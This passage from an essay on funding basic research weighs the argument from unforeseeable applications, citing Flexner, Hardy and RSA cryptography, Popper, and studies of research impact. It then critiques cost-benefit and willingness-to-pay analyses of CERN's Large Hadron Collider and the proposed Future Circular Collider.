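These dangers come from biology, and a collider would not help anyone design a virus. An average of the harms is therefore no better a guide to a particular project than an average of the benefits. Bergström suggests as a rule of thumb that the more useful people think a field is, the more dangerous it is likely to be and the less money it should get. He would move some of the money to the humanities, which he calls fairly harmless. This rule would also favor a collider whose results had no applications, but its defenders would then have to justify the cost by the pleasure it gave, the curiosity it satisfied or the value of the knowledge itself. Dummett warned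 against trusting scientists who say their work is useless. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is said to have thanked God that his research had no practical use, and physicists built the atomic bomb within eight years of his death.

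## Applications that nobody can foresee

If the story about Rutherford is true, he misjudged his own research. Defenders of basic research cite mistakes like his to argue that when even the discoverers can't tell what a discovery will be good for, a government has little chance of doing so. They conclude that it should pay scientists to follow their curiosity and expect some of what they find to be useful.

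### The case for funding curiosity

The most famous version of this argument comes from *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939). Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, describes asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi, and Flexner told him that Marconi's contribution was practically negligible. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected them in 1887 and 1888. According to Flexner, neither was interested in uses, and Marconi merely added the last technical detail.

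Flexner tells a similar story about Paul Ehrlich, who as a medical student in Strasbourg neglected his dissections and covered his desk with spots of coloured dye. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said he was just trying things. Hospitals worldwide later used his staining methods to examine blood.

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research during the Second World War, made the same argument to the President in *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945). He called it statistically certain that some fraction of basic research would lead to highly useful discoveries, though nobody could accurately predict the results of any one investigation. He expected progress against heart disease and cancer to come from discoveries in unrelated subjects.

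The argument from unforeseen applications values knowledge only for what comes of it, though people often offer it as praise of knowledge for its own sake. Scientific American's *Science, priorities, and the challenges of sharing a world* compares research defended in this way to a "mystery box" that is bound to contain something good. Suppose CERN knew for certain that nobody would ever find a use for anything the Future Circular Collider discovered. The argument would then give no reason to build the collider, while Robert Wilson's argument about painters and poets would be as strong as before.

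Flexner partly recognised this. He wrote that he was not citing practical results to justify the work of Rutherford or Einstein, and he wanted to abolish the word "use". But he also argued that all the waste in the history of bacteriology was nothing compared with the benefits, which is a cost-benefit argument.

Some of his examples don't involve curiosity. A French rayon factory discovered a better way of spinning when its water supply failed. Mathematicians developed probability theory to make sense of gambling, and insurers later built their business on it. These cases show that practical work has unforeseen uses too, so they give no reason to prefer research done out of curiosity.

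### From number theory to secret messages

Number theory, the study of whole numbers, is the favourite modern example. G. H. Hardy, one of the leading number theorists of his time, wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that no discovery of his had made, or was likely to make, "the least difference to the amenity of the world". He found some comfort in this uselessness. He wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed very unlikely anyone would for many years.

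G. H. Hardy was less boastful about the uselessness of number theory than people who quote him suggest. He said that no mathematician would regret it if the subject could relieve human suffering, and he allowed that time might change his verdict. He was also wrong to think his own work useless, since a short letter he published in 1908 set out what became a basic principle of genetics.

Number theory found its great application in public-key cryptography. Older codes required the sender and the receiver to share a secret key beforehand, often by courier. In a public-key system, the receiver publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps another that unlocks it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, published a practical method in 1978, now known as RSA. They illustrated it with small numbers:

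1. The receiver chooses two prime numbers, 47 and 59, and multiplies them to get 2,773.
2. The receiver subtracts one from each prime and multiplies again: 46 × 58 = 2,668.
3. The receiver finds two numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2,668. The numbers 17 and 157 work, because 17 × 157 = 2,669.
4. The receiver publishes 2,773 and 17, and keeps 157 secret.
5. A sender turns the letters "IT" into 920, since I is the 9th letter and T the 20th. The sender raises 920 to the 17th power, divides by 2,773 and sends the remainder, 948.
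6. The receiver raises 948 to the 157th power, divides by 2,773 and gets back the remainder 920.

The last step works because of a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated for prime numbers in 1640 and Leonhard Euler generalised in the eighteenth century. The inventors believed that an eavesdropper who knows 2,773 and 17 could find the secret number only by an attack at least as hard as splitting 2,773 into its two primes. That is easy for 2,773, but Rivest and colleagues calculated that the fastest method they knew would take 3.8 billion years for a 200-digit number. A team split a number of that length in 2005, using better mathematics and many computers, so people now use longer numbers. Rivest and colleagues also used a theorem about how common primes are, a subject close to Hardy's own work, to show that a computer could find a suitable 100-digit prime after about 115 attempts.

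British government mathematicians had discovered public-key cryptography earlier. According to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, Ellis raised the possibility as early as 1970 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept the work secret until 1997. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* recounts that Cocks found a method much like RSA in 1973, soon after giving up a doctorate in number theory. Their group's main job was to supply secure codes to the government and armed forces, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. So number theory had acquired a military purpose 33 years after Hardy's book. Public-key methods now underlie most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

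The story is good evidence that experts can be badly wrong about what their subject can be used for. But number theory cost so little that the case for funding it would have been strong even if its chance of being useful had been tiny. Fermat was a lawyer who did mathematics in his spare time, and Hardy needed little more than a salary and paper. Rivest and colleagues found the application while working on a practical problem, how to make electronic mail private, and the US Navy helped to pay for their work.

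### Why nobody could have known

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason for thinking that such failures of foresight are unavoidable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against Marxists and others who claimed to have discovered the laws of history:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict by scientific methods how our knowledge will grow.
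3. So we cannot predict the course of history.

He supported the second step by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A physicist who could state next year's theory, along with the evidence for it, would already have the theory. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the predictor has to describe one, and in doing so invents it.

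The uses of a discovery usually depend on other discoveries. Fermat could not have foreseen RSA encryption without also foreseeing computers and electronic mail. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi recalled that on a BBC radio programme in January 1945, someone asked him and Bertrand Russell about the practical uses of relativity. Neither could think of any, though the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima seven months later.

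Popper's argument shows that we can't describe the content of a future discovery, but we can often say what the discovery would be for. In 1940 people knew what a polio vaccine would do, though nobody knew how to make one. The argument also doesn't stop us from estimating how often discoveries of a certain kind prove useful, just as a life insurer can estimate roughly how many customers will die this year without knowing which ones. And it applies to engineers as much as to physicists, so it gives no special support to basic research.

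### How often basic research ends in use

In the 1960s two American government agencies paid for large studies of where useful technology comes from, and the studies reached opposite conclusions. Project Hindsight examined weapons systems such as the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft to identify the research that had made each one better than its predecessor. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES) did something similar for five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder and the electron microscope.

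| | Project Hindsight (1967) | TRACES (1968) |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| What it examined | 20 weapons systems | 5 innovations, mostly civilian |
| How far back it looked | About 20 years | 50 years or more |
| Key events it found | About 700 | About 340 |
| Share from research with no application in view | 0.3% | About 70% |

Much of the difference between Hindsight and TRACES comes from how far back each study went. TRACES found that research with no application in view was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, which is mostly earlier than the period Hindsight covered. A study of radio that started twenty years before Marconi's first patent would have missed Maxwell. The agencies' interests may also have played a part, since each paid for a study that supported its own way of spending money.

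A government cannot learn from either study how likely basic research is to prove useful, because both began with successes and worked backwards. TRACES found about 240 useful pieces of basic research. If scientists had done 1,000 such pieces of work in the relevant fields, nearly a quarter would have been useful to these innovations; if they had done a million, only about one in 4,000 would have been. The finding that 70 per cent of the key events were basic research fits both cases equally well.

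Lists of famous successes, such as Flexner's, leave out the failures. He mentions Maxwell and Ehrlich but not the many curious people of their time whose work led nowhere, because nobody remembers them. Malescio (2007), in *Justifying the funding of basic science*, adds the example of Enrico Fermi, who in 1934 put paraffin in front of a beam of neutrons on a sudden impulse and found that slowing them made them far better at transforming atomic nuclei. To judge how often such impulses lead to discoveries, we would need to know how many other physicists acted on impulse and learned nothing. Such lists also leave out what the same scientists might have achieved by working on practical problems directly.

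A better study begins with a set of research projects and follows them forward. In 2003, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced 101 papers that leading basic science journals had published between 1979 and 1983. Each paper had reported a discovery with clear medical promise. About twenty years later, five of the discoveries had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of them widely. Scientists had foreseen a use for each discovery, and were usually too optimistic.

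In a 2017 study of more than 365,000 American medical research grants, Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat found no consistent difference between basic and applied projects in how likely a patent was to cite the results. In 2019 Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an extra $10 million of public money for research on a disease led to between two and three more patents by companies, about half of them for other diseases. These studies are much better evidence for unpredictability than Flexner's anecdotes because they cover far more projects and include the failures.

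Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones looked beyond medicine in 2017, using 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research papers. Among papers that other papers had cited at least once, 80 per cent connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, typically two to four links long. A patent on a camera might cite a paper on lenses, which cites a paper on glass, which cites the paper in question, but the inventor might have managed without that last paper. Many patents also never earn any money.

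The evidence supports Bush's claim that some basic research will prove useful. It suggests that the fraction is not tiny in medicine, but it has much less bearing on particle physics.

### The odds a project needs

Even a small chance of a huge benefit can justify an expensive project. Suppose the benefits that economists can foresee from a collider fall €4 billion short of its costs. Suppose also that its discoveries might lead to some unforeseen application worth €400 billion. If S is the shortfall and B is the value of the application, the project breaks even when the probability of the application is:

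p = S / B = 4 / 400 = 1%

One per cent may seem a modest thing to ask. But an application of this kind would probably take decades to arrive, so economists would discount it. If someone else would have found it later anyway, the collider deserves credit only for the time saved, and harmful applications count against it. Each allowance raises the probability that the project needs:

| Assumption, added to those above it | What the application is worth today | Probability needed |
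|---|---|---|
| It arrives at once | €400 billion | 1% |
| It arrives in 50 years, with a discount rate of 3% | €91 billion | 4.4% |
| Without the collider, it would arrive ten years later | €23 billion | 17% |
| An equally large harm is half as likely | €12 billion, after subtracting the harm | 34% |

The record of similar projects gives only a rough estimate of the real probability. Suppose 30 earlier accelerators had produced no discovery that led to an application on this scale. That would happen 74 per cent of the time if each had a 1 per cent chance, 26 per cent of the time if each had a 4.4 per cent chance, and about once in 300 times if each had a 17 per cent chance. Such a record could therefore rule out a chance as high as 17 per cent, but it would not settle whether the collider's chance reached 1 per cent or 4.4 per cent.

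It is also unclear which projects are similar enough to count. Hospitals use positrons in PET scanners, and archaeologists have used muons, heavier relatives of the electron, to find a hidden space inside the Great Pyramid. If all discoveries of particles count, the record is quite good. But physicists first found both of these particles in the 1930s in cosmic rays, without needing an accelerator. The heavier particles discovered later with large accelerators, such as the W boson and the top quark, have no practical use so far. A defender of the collider will prefer to count all particles and a critic only those found with large accelerators, and neither is obviously wrong.

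Economists who study colliders call the value of unforeseen uses quasi-option value. The break-even calculation can't estimate this value, but it clarifies the claim that something useful is bound to turn up.

### Unforeseen harms

Nobody can foresee all the harms of a discovery either. Flexner knew that chemists had made explosives and poison gas possible, but he blamed soldiers and politicians for misusing them. A utilitarian deciding what to fund has to count the deaths whoever is to blame, even if Flexner's judgement about guilt was fair. Dijkgraaf, a later director of Flexner's institute, writes that Flexner unintentionally enabled the nuclear and digital revolutions. One of Flexner's first appointments there was Einstein, who in August 1939 urged President Roosevelt to begin work on an atomic bomb.

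Mathematical discoveries made public-key cryptography possible, and further discoveries may break its codes. On 5 December 2026, the artificial intelligence companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the methods affected, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a version that banks use. Replacing the vulnerable systems will still be expensive, and criminals or hostile governments may find the same weaknesses before everyone has done so.

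Some philosophers think this kind of ignorance is a problem for every choice. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that even trivial acts affect who meets whom and which children they have, and so change who will exist for the rest of history. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, he says, we have practically no idea which acts are right.

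A common reply is that the unforeseeable consequences cancel out. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would lead to a tyrant than that killing her would, so he should judge by the consequences he could foresee. This reply works for everyday decisions, but it would defeat the argument for the collider, because if the unknown uses of a discovery are as likely to be bad as good, they add nothing to its expected value. Flexner and Bush therefore need evidence that the unknown uses are good on balance.

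Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts the reply for simple cases like the bandit's but thinks many important choices are different. In these cases we have real reasons to expect both large indirect benefits and large indirect harms, and we don't know how to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for example, may affect the size of the population, which may be good or bad for later generations. Research as a whole seems similar, since it predictably produces both medicines and weapons.

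One answer to Greaves is that we should make our best guess at the probabilities and act on it. Greaves takes seriously the possibility that only a range of probabilities would be reasonable, not a single guess. If the reasonable estimates of the collider's chance of producing a great application ran from 0.5 to 5 per cent, and the collider needed a 1 per cent chance to break even, some estimates would favour building it and others would not. On one view, a government could then reasonably do either. The economist Tyler Cowen answers instead that a large enough benefit in the near future can still decide the matter when we can't foresee the later effects. This is sensible advice, but it would usually favour vaccines over colliders, because their near-term benefits are larger.

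The record of rising incomes and longer lives gives some reason to expect the unknown effects of research in general to be good, though a future catastrophe could reverse that judgement. Hardly any of that record concerns heavy particles, so a government deciding on the collider is closer to the bandit's position and should give the collider's unknown applications little weight in either direction.

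### Who should choose

Someone has to decide which research to fund, even if nobody can foresee which will be useful. Polanyi thought scientists should decide. Pamuk (2018), in *Justifying Public Funding for Science*, explains that Polanyi compared scientists to people in a free market, who coordinate without a central plan. Each scientist looks at what others have found and takes the next step that seems most promising, as if adding to a shared jigsaw puzzle. In Polanyi's view, officials who try to steer the work towards a practical goal will fail, because they can't know where the next important discovery will come from.

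Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist, accepts that research is unpredictable but denies that this supports leaving the choice of projects to scientists. If nobody can tell which projects will succeed, a government might as well fund them all equally or choose among them at random. To justify leaving the choice to scientists, Polanyi also needs his comparison of science to a jigsaw puzzle, which implies that only a few next steps are possible and that scientists in the field can see them. His argument therefore assumes that specialists can predict the next step fairly well, even though he denies that anyone else can.

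Pamuk uses Thomas Kuhn's work to question Polanyi's comparison of science to a jigsaw puzzle. Kuhn held that scientists normally work within a shared framework of methods and assumptions, and that the greatest advances come when a new framework replaces it. Scientists trained in the old framework resist the change. If they also control funding, they can deny it to people who challenge them and prevent the surprises that Polanyi hoped for.

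Polanyi could reply that experts have some foresight, even if it is far from perfect, and there is evidence for this. In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 American medical research grants, Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that funded projects with reviewer scores one standard deviation worse produced 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. Choosing at random would therefore waste useful information. But these differences are small, and other researchers who analysed part of the same data found that reviewers were poor at ranking the best proposals.

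A reasonable compromise is to let experts reject the weak proposals and then draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this for some of its grants since 2013, and the British Academy began doing it for small grants in 2022. Pamuk's argument is strongest when a committee has many good applications and no reliable way to choose among them.

Neither dividing research money equally nor awarding it by lottery would suit a collider. If CERN divided its €1.33 billion a year equally among 10,000 physicists, each would get €133,000 and nobody could build anything large. If a lottery selected the Future Circular Collider, that one project would use up the money for thousands of others.

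Polanyi's argument doesn't suit a collider either. The scientists he describes make many independent choices and change direction whenever somebody finds something new. A collider commits thousands of scientists to one plan for decades. They can still decide how to analyse the data, but they can't turn the collider into a different kind of experiment if the interesting physics turns out to need one. A planner who believed that nobody can predict where discoveries will come from would be wary of that commitment.

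### A broad portfolio or one machine

The price of the collider, €16.2 billion, would also pay for 8,100 research grants of €2 million each. Funding more projects does not by itself make the grants a better way to seek unforeseeable applications. If each grant had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a €400 billion application, together they would have about an 8 per cent chance of producing at least one. A collider with the same chance would be roughly as good an investment.

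We can't infer from our ignorance whether the collider has that chance. The collider costs 8,100 times as much as a grant, so it is a much worse bet if every project is equally likely to succeed, but as good as the grants if the chance of success is proportional to spending. The truth is probably in between, since thousands of people would work on the collider and some of them would have ideas about magnets or computing that had little to do with the Higgs boson.

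Other considerations favour the grants more clearly. After three years, a government can stop funding the ones that are going badly and give the money to something better, whereas a half-built tunnel is useless. Grants can also cover many fields, which matters because unforeseen applications often combine work from several. RSA needed both number theory and computer science, and a country that had paid for only one of these would have been less likely to discover it.

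But a portfolio that left out every large machine would be narrower than it could be. Malescio compares short-term research to a search that gets stuck in the nearest valley because it lacks the energy to cross the next ridge, and some advances in physics require expensive equipment. Building the collider would cost about €1.1 billion a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of global spending on research and development, so the world could build it and still fund a very wide range of other work.

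The argument from unforeseen applications therefore supports funding a broad range of research, which can include a large machine. It gives no reason to choose this machine over another, or to cut thousands of smaller projects to pay for it. If CERN's member states rejected the collider in 2028 and spent the money on 8,100 grants across the sciences, Bush's argument would give him no grounds to object.

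## Putting a price on knowledge that has no use

CERN's member states can't use unforeseen applications to decide whether to build a particular collider, but economists have tried to add up the foreseeable benefits of the LHC and its proposed successor. They have also tried to put a price on the knowledge itself by asking members of the public what they would pay for discoveries they will never use.

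The best-known attempt is *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016). Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis for roads and railways, but experts have doubted that it could work for basic research. In 2014 the OECD preferred a qualitative study of CERN, partly because critics might attack the numbers. Florio and colleagues chose the LHC as a hard test because if they could analyse the world's largest accelerator, whose discoveries have no predictable economic use, they could presumably analyse anything simpler.

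### The accounts of the Large Hadron Collider

A project's net present value is its total benefits minus its total costs, after converting amounts from different years into the money of a single year. The economists' formula was, in a shortened form:

Net present value = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ + EXV

Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, counting from 2013, and r is a discount rate of 3 per cent. A euro spent in 1993 therefore counts as €1.81, and a euro spent in 2025 as 70 cents. EXV is existence value, which is what people would pay for something to exist, or to be known, although they will never use it. (An earlier formula in the paper has a minus sign before this term, evidently by mistake, since the economists add it when they calculate the result.)

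The costs from 1993 to 2025 came to €13.5 billion. This covers building and running the LHC and its four main experiments, but not the scientists' salaries or the eventual cost of dismantling the machine. It includes only a tenth of CERN's administrative costs, because the economists assumed the laboratory would have had the rest anyway. They tested this assumption and found that the result stayed positive as long as they charged no more than about three quarters of those costs to the LHC.

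They then asked who gains from the machine:

| Who benefits | What the economists counted | € billion |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Outside researchers' papers that build on LHC papers, plus citations and downloads | 0.3 |
| Students and young researchers | Higher pay over a 40-year career for about 36,800 people | 5.5 |
| Firms and other organisations | Suppliers' extra profits from other customers, and free software | 5.4 |
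| Visitors and audiences | Travel costs, and time spent on news, websites and social media | 2.1 |
| The wider public | Existence value | 3.2 |
| Total | | 16.4 |

The figure for firms comes from an earlier version of the analysis, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Large Hadron Collider to 2025 and beyond* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2015), so the items add up to slightly more than the total.

Some of these estimates are fairly rough. To value training, researchers surveyed 384 current and former LHC workers. Those who had since found other jobs thought the experience had raised their pay by 9.3 per cent on average. The researchers added 2.5 percentage points because some had moved into better-paid industries. They would have preferred to compare the former workers with similar people who had trained elsewhere, but most had left CERN too recently. People aren't very good at judging what they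 would have earned otherwise, and anyone able enough to get into CERN might have done well anyway.

The largest single item in the software estimate is GEANT4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter. About fifty research centres, space agencies and firms use it. The economists assumed that without it, each user would have had to develop something similar. GEANT4 had cost around €35 million to write by 2013. After allowing for the users that had helped to write it, the economists valued it at €2.8 billion, nearly as much as the LHC's whole surplus. This method overstates the benefit to users that would have done without the program rather than pay to develop one. A hospital supplier that would have paid at most €1 million for it, for example, gains only €1 million by getting it free.

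The economists gave a range to each of the 19 uncertain quantities in the analysis. For example, the number of young researchers could be up to 15 per cent above or below the best estimate. A computer picked a random value from each range, calculated the net present value, and repeated this until it had 10,000 results. The average was €2.9 billion, and fewer than 9 per cent of the results were negative. Florio and colleagues conclude that there is around a 90 per cent chance that the LHC's benefits exceed its costs.

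That percentage allows for uncertainty about the numbers but not about the methods. In all 10,000 draws, for instance, GEANT4 was valued at what its users would have spent to replace it. Someone who doubts that assumption should have less confidence in the result than the percentage suggests.

### A cup of coffee a year

Florio and colleagues divided the value of the discoveries themselves into two parts. One was quasi-option value, the value of unforeseen uses. Environmental economists had used the term for the value of postponing an irreversible decision until more is known. Florio and colleagues thought this value couldn't be measured for the LHC, since nobody can say how knowing that the Higgs boson exists might be useful. They assumed it wasn't negative and set it to zero. They call this their main conservative assumption, but it is conservative only if the unforeseen uses do more good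 than harm.

The other part was existence value, an idea that economists had developed for nature. John Krutilla pointed out in 1967 that many people care about the survival of wild places they will never visit. This value has no market price, so economists ask people directly what it is worth to them, a method called contingent valuation. The method became famous after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, when researchers asked Americans what they would pay to prevent another such spill. A panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow then wrote guidelines for the American government on conducting these surveys.

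*Willingness to Pay for Basic Research* (Catalano, Florio and Giffoni, 2016) describes a survey about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) of about 1,000 students at universities in Italy, Spain, France and Britain in 2014 and 2015. Each student read a shortened version of Wikipedia's article on the LHC, with five photographs. An interviewer then asked how much tax they would pay for it each year for 30 years, and they could choose nothing, 50 cents, €1 or €2. The researchers picked these amounts because Fabiola Gianotti, later CERN's director-general, had told an audience in 2008 that CERN cost each taxpayer the price of a cup of coffee a year.

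Of the students, 27 per cent chose nothing, 8 per cent chose 50 cents, 22 per cent chose €1 and 43 per cent chose €2. Florio and colleagues turned these answers into a total as follows:

1. They assumed that everyone without a degree would pay nothing.
2. They counted 73 per cent of the graduates aged 18 to 74 in CERN's member states, since 73 per cent of the students had offered something.
3. They added 21 per cent for people in other countries, which is those countries' share of visitors to CERN.
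4. They let the annual payment vary between 10 cents and €2, with amounts near €2 the most likely. This gives an average of about €1.37.
5. They multiplied by 30 years, without discounting, to get about €41 a person.

The result was €3.2 billion, which implies about 78 million people paying.

Florio and colleagues don't report the LHC's result without existence value, but anyone can do the subtraction from their figures:

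€16.4 billion − €3.2 billion − €13.5 billion = −€0.3 billion

Without the students' answers, the expected result is a loss of €0.3 billion. That is very small compared with the uncertainties, so it is fairer to say that the other benefits roughly cover the cost. If the 10,000 results were spread fairly evenly around their average, the chance of a positive one would drop from about 90 per cent to a little under half. The conclusion that the LHC very probably pays for itself therefore depends on the students' answers.

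Their answers also depended heavily on how the interviewers put the question. Only 19 per cent of students said they would contribute to the LHC when no sum was named, and 48 per cent didn't know. Fourteen per cent agreed to a single payment of €30, yet 65 per cent had accepted an annual tax of €1 or €2, which comes to at least €30 over 30 years. Students are short of cash, and a euro in 2040 is a smaller sacrifice than a euro today, but these reasons are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Many students probably thought €2 a year was too little to worry about.

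Catalano and colleagues estimated from the answers about the single payment that students would pay €7.70 each on average. The LHC analysis instead used the annual answers, which come to about €30 per graduate, including those who would pay nothing. Using €7.70 instead of €30 would put existence value at about €0.8 billion and the LHC's expected surplus at about €0.5 billion.

Some of the economists' other choices lower the estimate. They capped offers at €2, and many of the 43 per cent who chose that amount might have offered more. They also assumed that no one without a degree would pay anything, which is hard to believe. The true existence value could be several times higher or lower than €3.2 billion, and a survey of students isn't enough to determine which.

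### Papers at cost price

The LHC scientists' own papers add nothing to the surplus. Florio and colleagues assumed that these papers were worth what they cost to produce, which is mainly their authors' salaries. The value of the papers then cancels out the salaries, so Florio and colleagues left out both. They also used authors' salaries to value papers by outside researchers.

Herwig Schopper, a physicist who ran CERN from 1981 to 1988, objects to this method in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015). He argues that the value of a scientific result has nothing to do with the time people spent on it or what they earned, and asks how anyone could value the discovery of the Higgs boson by multiplying hours by salaries. By this method, the discovery would have been worth twice as much if CERN had paid its physicists twice as much, and ten years of fruitless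 work would be worth as much as ten years that ended in a Nobel Prize.

Counting citations doesn't solve the problem. Schopper recalls a comparison of laboratories in which one did particularly well because scientists kept citing an experiment that turned out to be wrong. Peter Higgs's paper on the mechanism that gives particles mass, by contrast, attracted few citations for many years. Higgs once said he would have trouble getting a professorship today. *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025) also rejects this approach for colliders. It accepts that publication costs and user fees can give a minimum value for the knowledge produced at some accelerators, but not at those built for curiosity-driven research.

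Florio and colleagues can reply that they were measuring only what scientists gain from publishing, not what the findings are worth to others. This answers the charge that they mistook scientists' wages for the value of a discovery. But it also means that the discovery barely enters the accounts. It appears in existence value and in the value of the time people spent reading the news. At the economists' average of €17 an hour, half a billion people spending two minutes each on the Higgs boson adds about €280 million.

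If there had been no Higgs boson to find but the LHC had run for just as long, the young researchers would have learned much the same skills, the suppliers would have made the same magnets, and the software would have worked equally well. Training and technology make up about two thirds of the benefits, so the accounts would have looked much the same. These benefits are a reason to pay for many kinds of ambitious technical projects, whether or not they lead to a discovery.

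Schopper raised two further difficulties. The analysis leaves out the cost of the LHC's tunnel because CERN had already paid for it when building its previous collider. But CERN had made the tunnel 27 kilometres long, instead of the 20 to 22 that the earlier machine needed, so that it could later hold a proton collider. CERN's founders also wanted the laboratory to bring nations together after the war, and nobody knows how to put a price on that.

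He still thought that scientists should welcome this kind of analysis, because they ought to account for public money, and that the estimates for training and technology were useful in themselves. But he objected to relying on the final figure. Florio and colleagues say that governments should also consider the scientific case, strategy and ethics, and that any remaining errors probably understate the benefits. Their 2015 version recommends the method to help choose between competing projects. It is probably better suited to that than to approving a single project, because an error that inflates every project's benefits by the same proportion won't change their order.

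### Larger surveys

Florio and Giffoni (2020) later surveyed a representative sample of French taxpayers about a future accelerator at CERN, and a slim majority accepted paying more tax for it. Willingness to pay varied with education, income and age, but most of all with people's existing knowledge of science and interest in it. In an earlier report, *Scientific Research at CERN as a Public Good*, Florio and Giffoni (2018) cautiously estimated that French citizens would pay one and a half times their existing contribution. That contribution was €2.70 a person in 2017, so the estimate comes to about €4 a year.

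The French results suggest that the LHC study's assumption that people without degrees would pay nothing was too strict. Fewer than half of French adults have a degree, so a majority of taxpayers could hardly have said yes if only graduates were willing to pay. But agreeing to pay €4 a year doesn't show a strong commitment to particle physics, and survey respondents didn't actually have to pay.

*Public Support and Ideological Resistance to Large-Scale Research Infrastructures* (2026), by Francesco Giffoni and colleagues, reports the largest survey, which covered 10,448 people in nine countries inside and outside Europe. About 66 per cent were willing to support a large new collider at CERN through their taxes, and 34 per cent would pay nothing.

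EPJ's *Identifying origins of anti-science sentiments for large-scale research projects* (2026), a summary from the journal that published the study, describes four kinds of reason among people in the second group. Some couldn't afford to contribute, some wanted the money spent on something other than research, and others preferred different research, such as medicine or work on climate change. Most people who gave these three reasons showed no hostility to science. Those with the fourth kind of reason, whom the researchers call protesters, distrusted publicly funded programmes and international organisations, saw science as the business of an elite, or thought that only people who benefit directly from CERN's research should pay for it.

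The protesters were often well educated, strongly interested in science and richer than average. This counts against scientists' common assumption that people oppose research because they don't know enough about it. It also makes the protesters' answers hard to interpret as prices. A rich person who loves physics but offers to pay nothing probably doesn't think that knowledge about the universe is worthless. The researchers, some of whom work at CERN, the institution in question, describe these attitudes as anti-science. That seems too strong for people who are interested in science but distrust the institutions that run it.

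An answer of zero from someone who would rather fund medicine doesn't record how much they value knowledge about particles. They may value it a good deal, but value other things more.

### The accounts of the next collider

CERN and outside economists have made a similar analysis of the Future Circular Collider, where digging could begin around 2033 if the member states approve it, according to Swissinfo. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) covers only the first of the two machines planned for the tunnel. It compares building this collider with building none after the LHC closes. The benefits come out at 1.20 times the costs, almost the same ratio as for the LHC, but the two analyses differ in what they include:

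| | LHC | Future Circular Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1993–2025 | 2024–2064 |
| Discount rate | 3% | 2.8% |
| Costs | €13.5 billion | 20.0 billion Swiss francs |
| Benefits | €16.4 billion | 24.0 billion francs |
| Net present value | €2.9 billion | 4.0 billion francs |
| Scientists' salaries and papers | Both left out | Both included |
| What the public would pay for the knowledge | Included | Left out |
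| Uses that nobody can foresee | Set to zero | Left out |

The new collider's benefits thus exceed its costs even without existence value, unlike the LHC's. Schopper's criticism matters more here, however, because 2.8 billion francs of the benefits come from scientific papers, which the economists again valued using the salaries of the people who would write them. Without the papers, the surplus would be 1.1 billion francs.

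The largest benefit, at 9.6 billion francs, goes to firms that supply the collider. They learn from the work and win further contracts elsewhere. The economists count 3.06 francs of benefit for each franc the project spends on high-technology contracts, and 1.96 francs for each franc it spends on simpler ones. In the LHC analysis, each euro of high-technology orders led to about €3 of extra sales, but Florio and colleagues counted only the profit on those sales as a benefit. They put that profit at 13.1 per cent of the sales, or about 39 cents per euro of orders.

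The feasibility report calls its figures profit multipliers, and if that is accurate, CERN's suppliers make remarkably large profits. But if the figures measure sales, as the similar figure for the LHC did, the benefit to suppliers should be about 1.3 billion francs instead of 9.6 billion, and the collider's costs would exceed its benefits by about 4.4 billion francs. With the larger multipliers, each extra franc that CERN spent on contracts of this kind would add two or three francs of benefits, so, strangely, a more expensive collider could look like a better investment.

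An earlier version of the analysis, *Results of the socio-economic impact study* (Gutleber, Alix and colleagues, 2024), gave a much better ratio of 1.66, with a range from 1.44 to 1.87. It did not subtract environmental harm, and it counted several benefits that the later report leaves out of its main result, including future computer platforms and the value of the tunnel to a second collider. The later version is more careful. But a ratio that fell from 1.66 to 1.20 in a year, mostly because economists changed their minds about what to include, is not precise enough to decide a close case.

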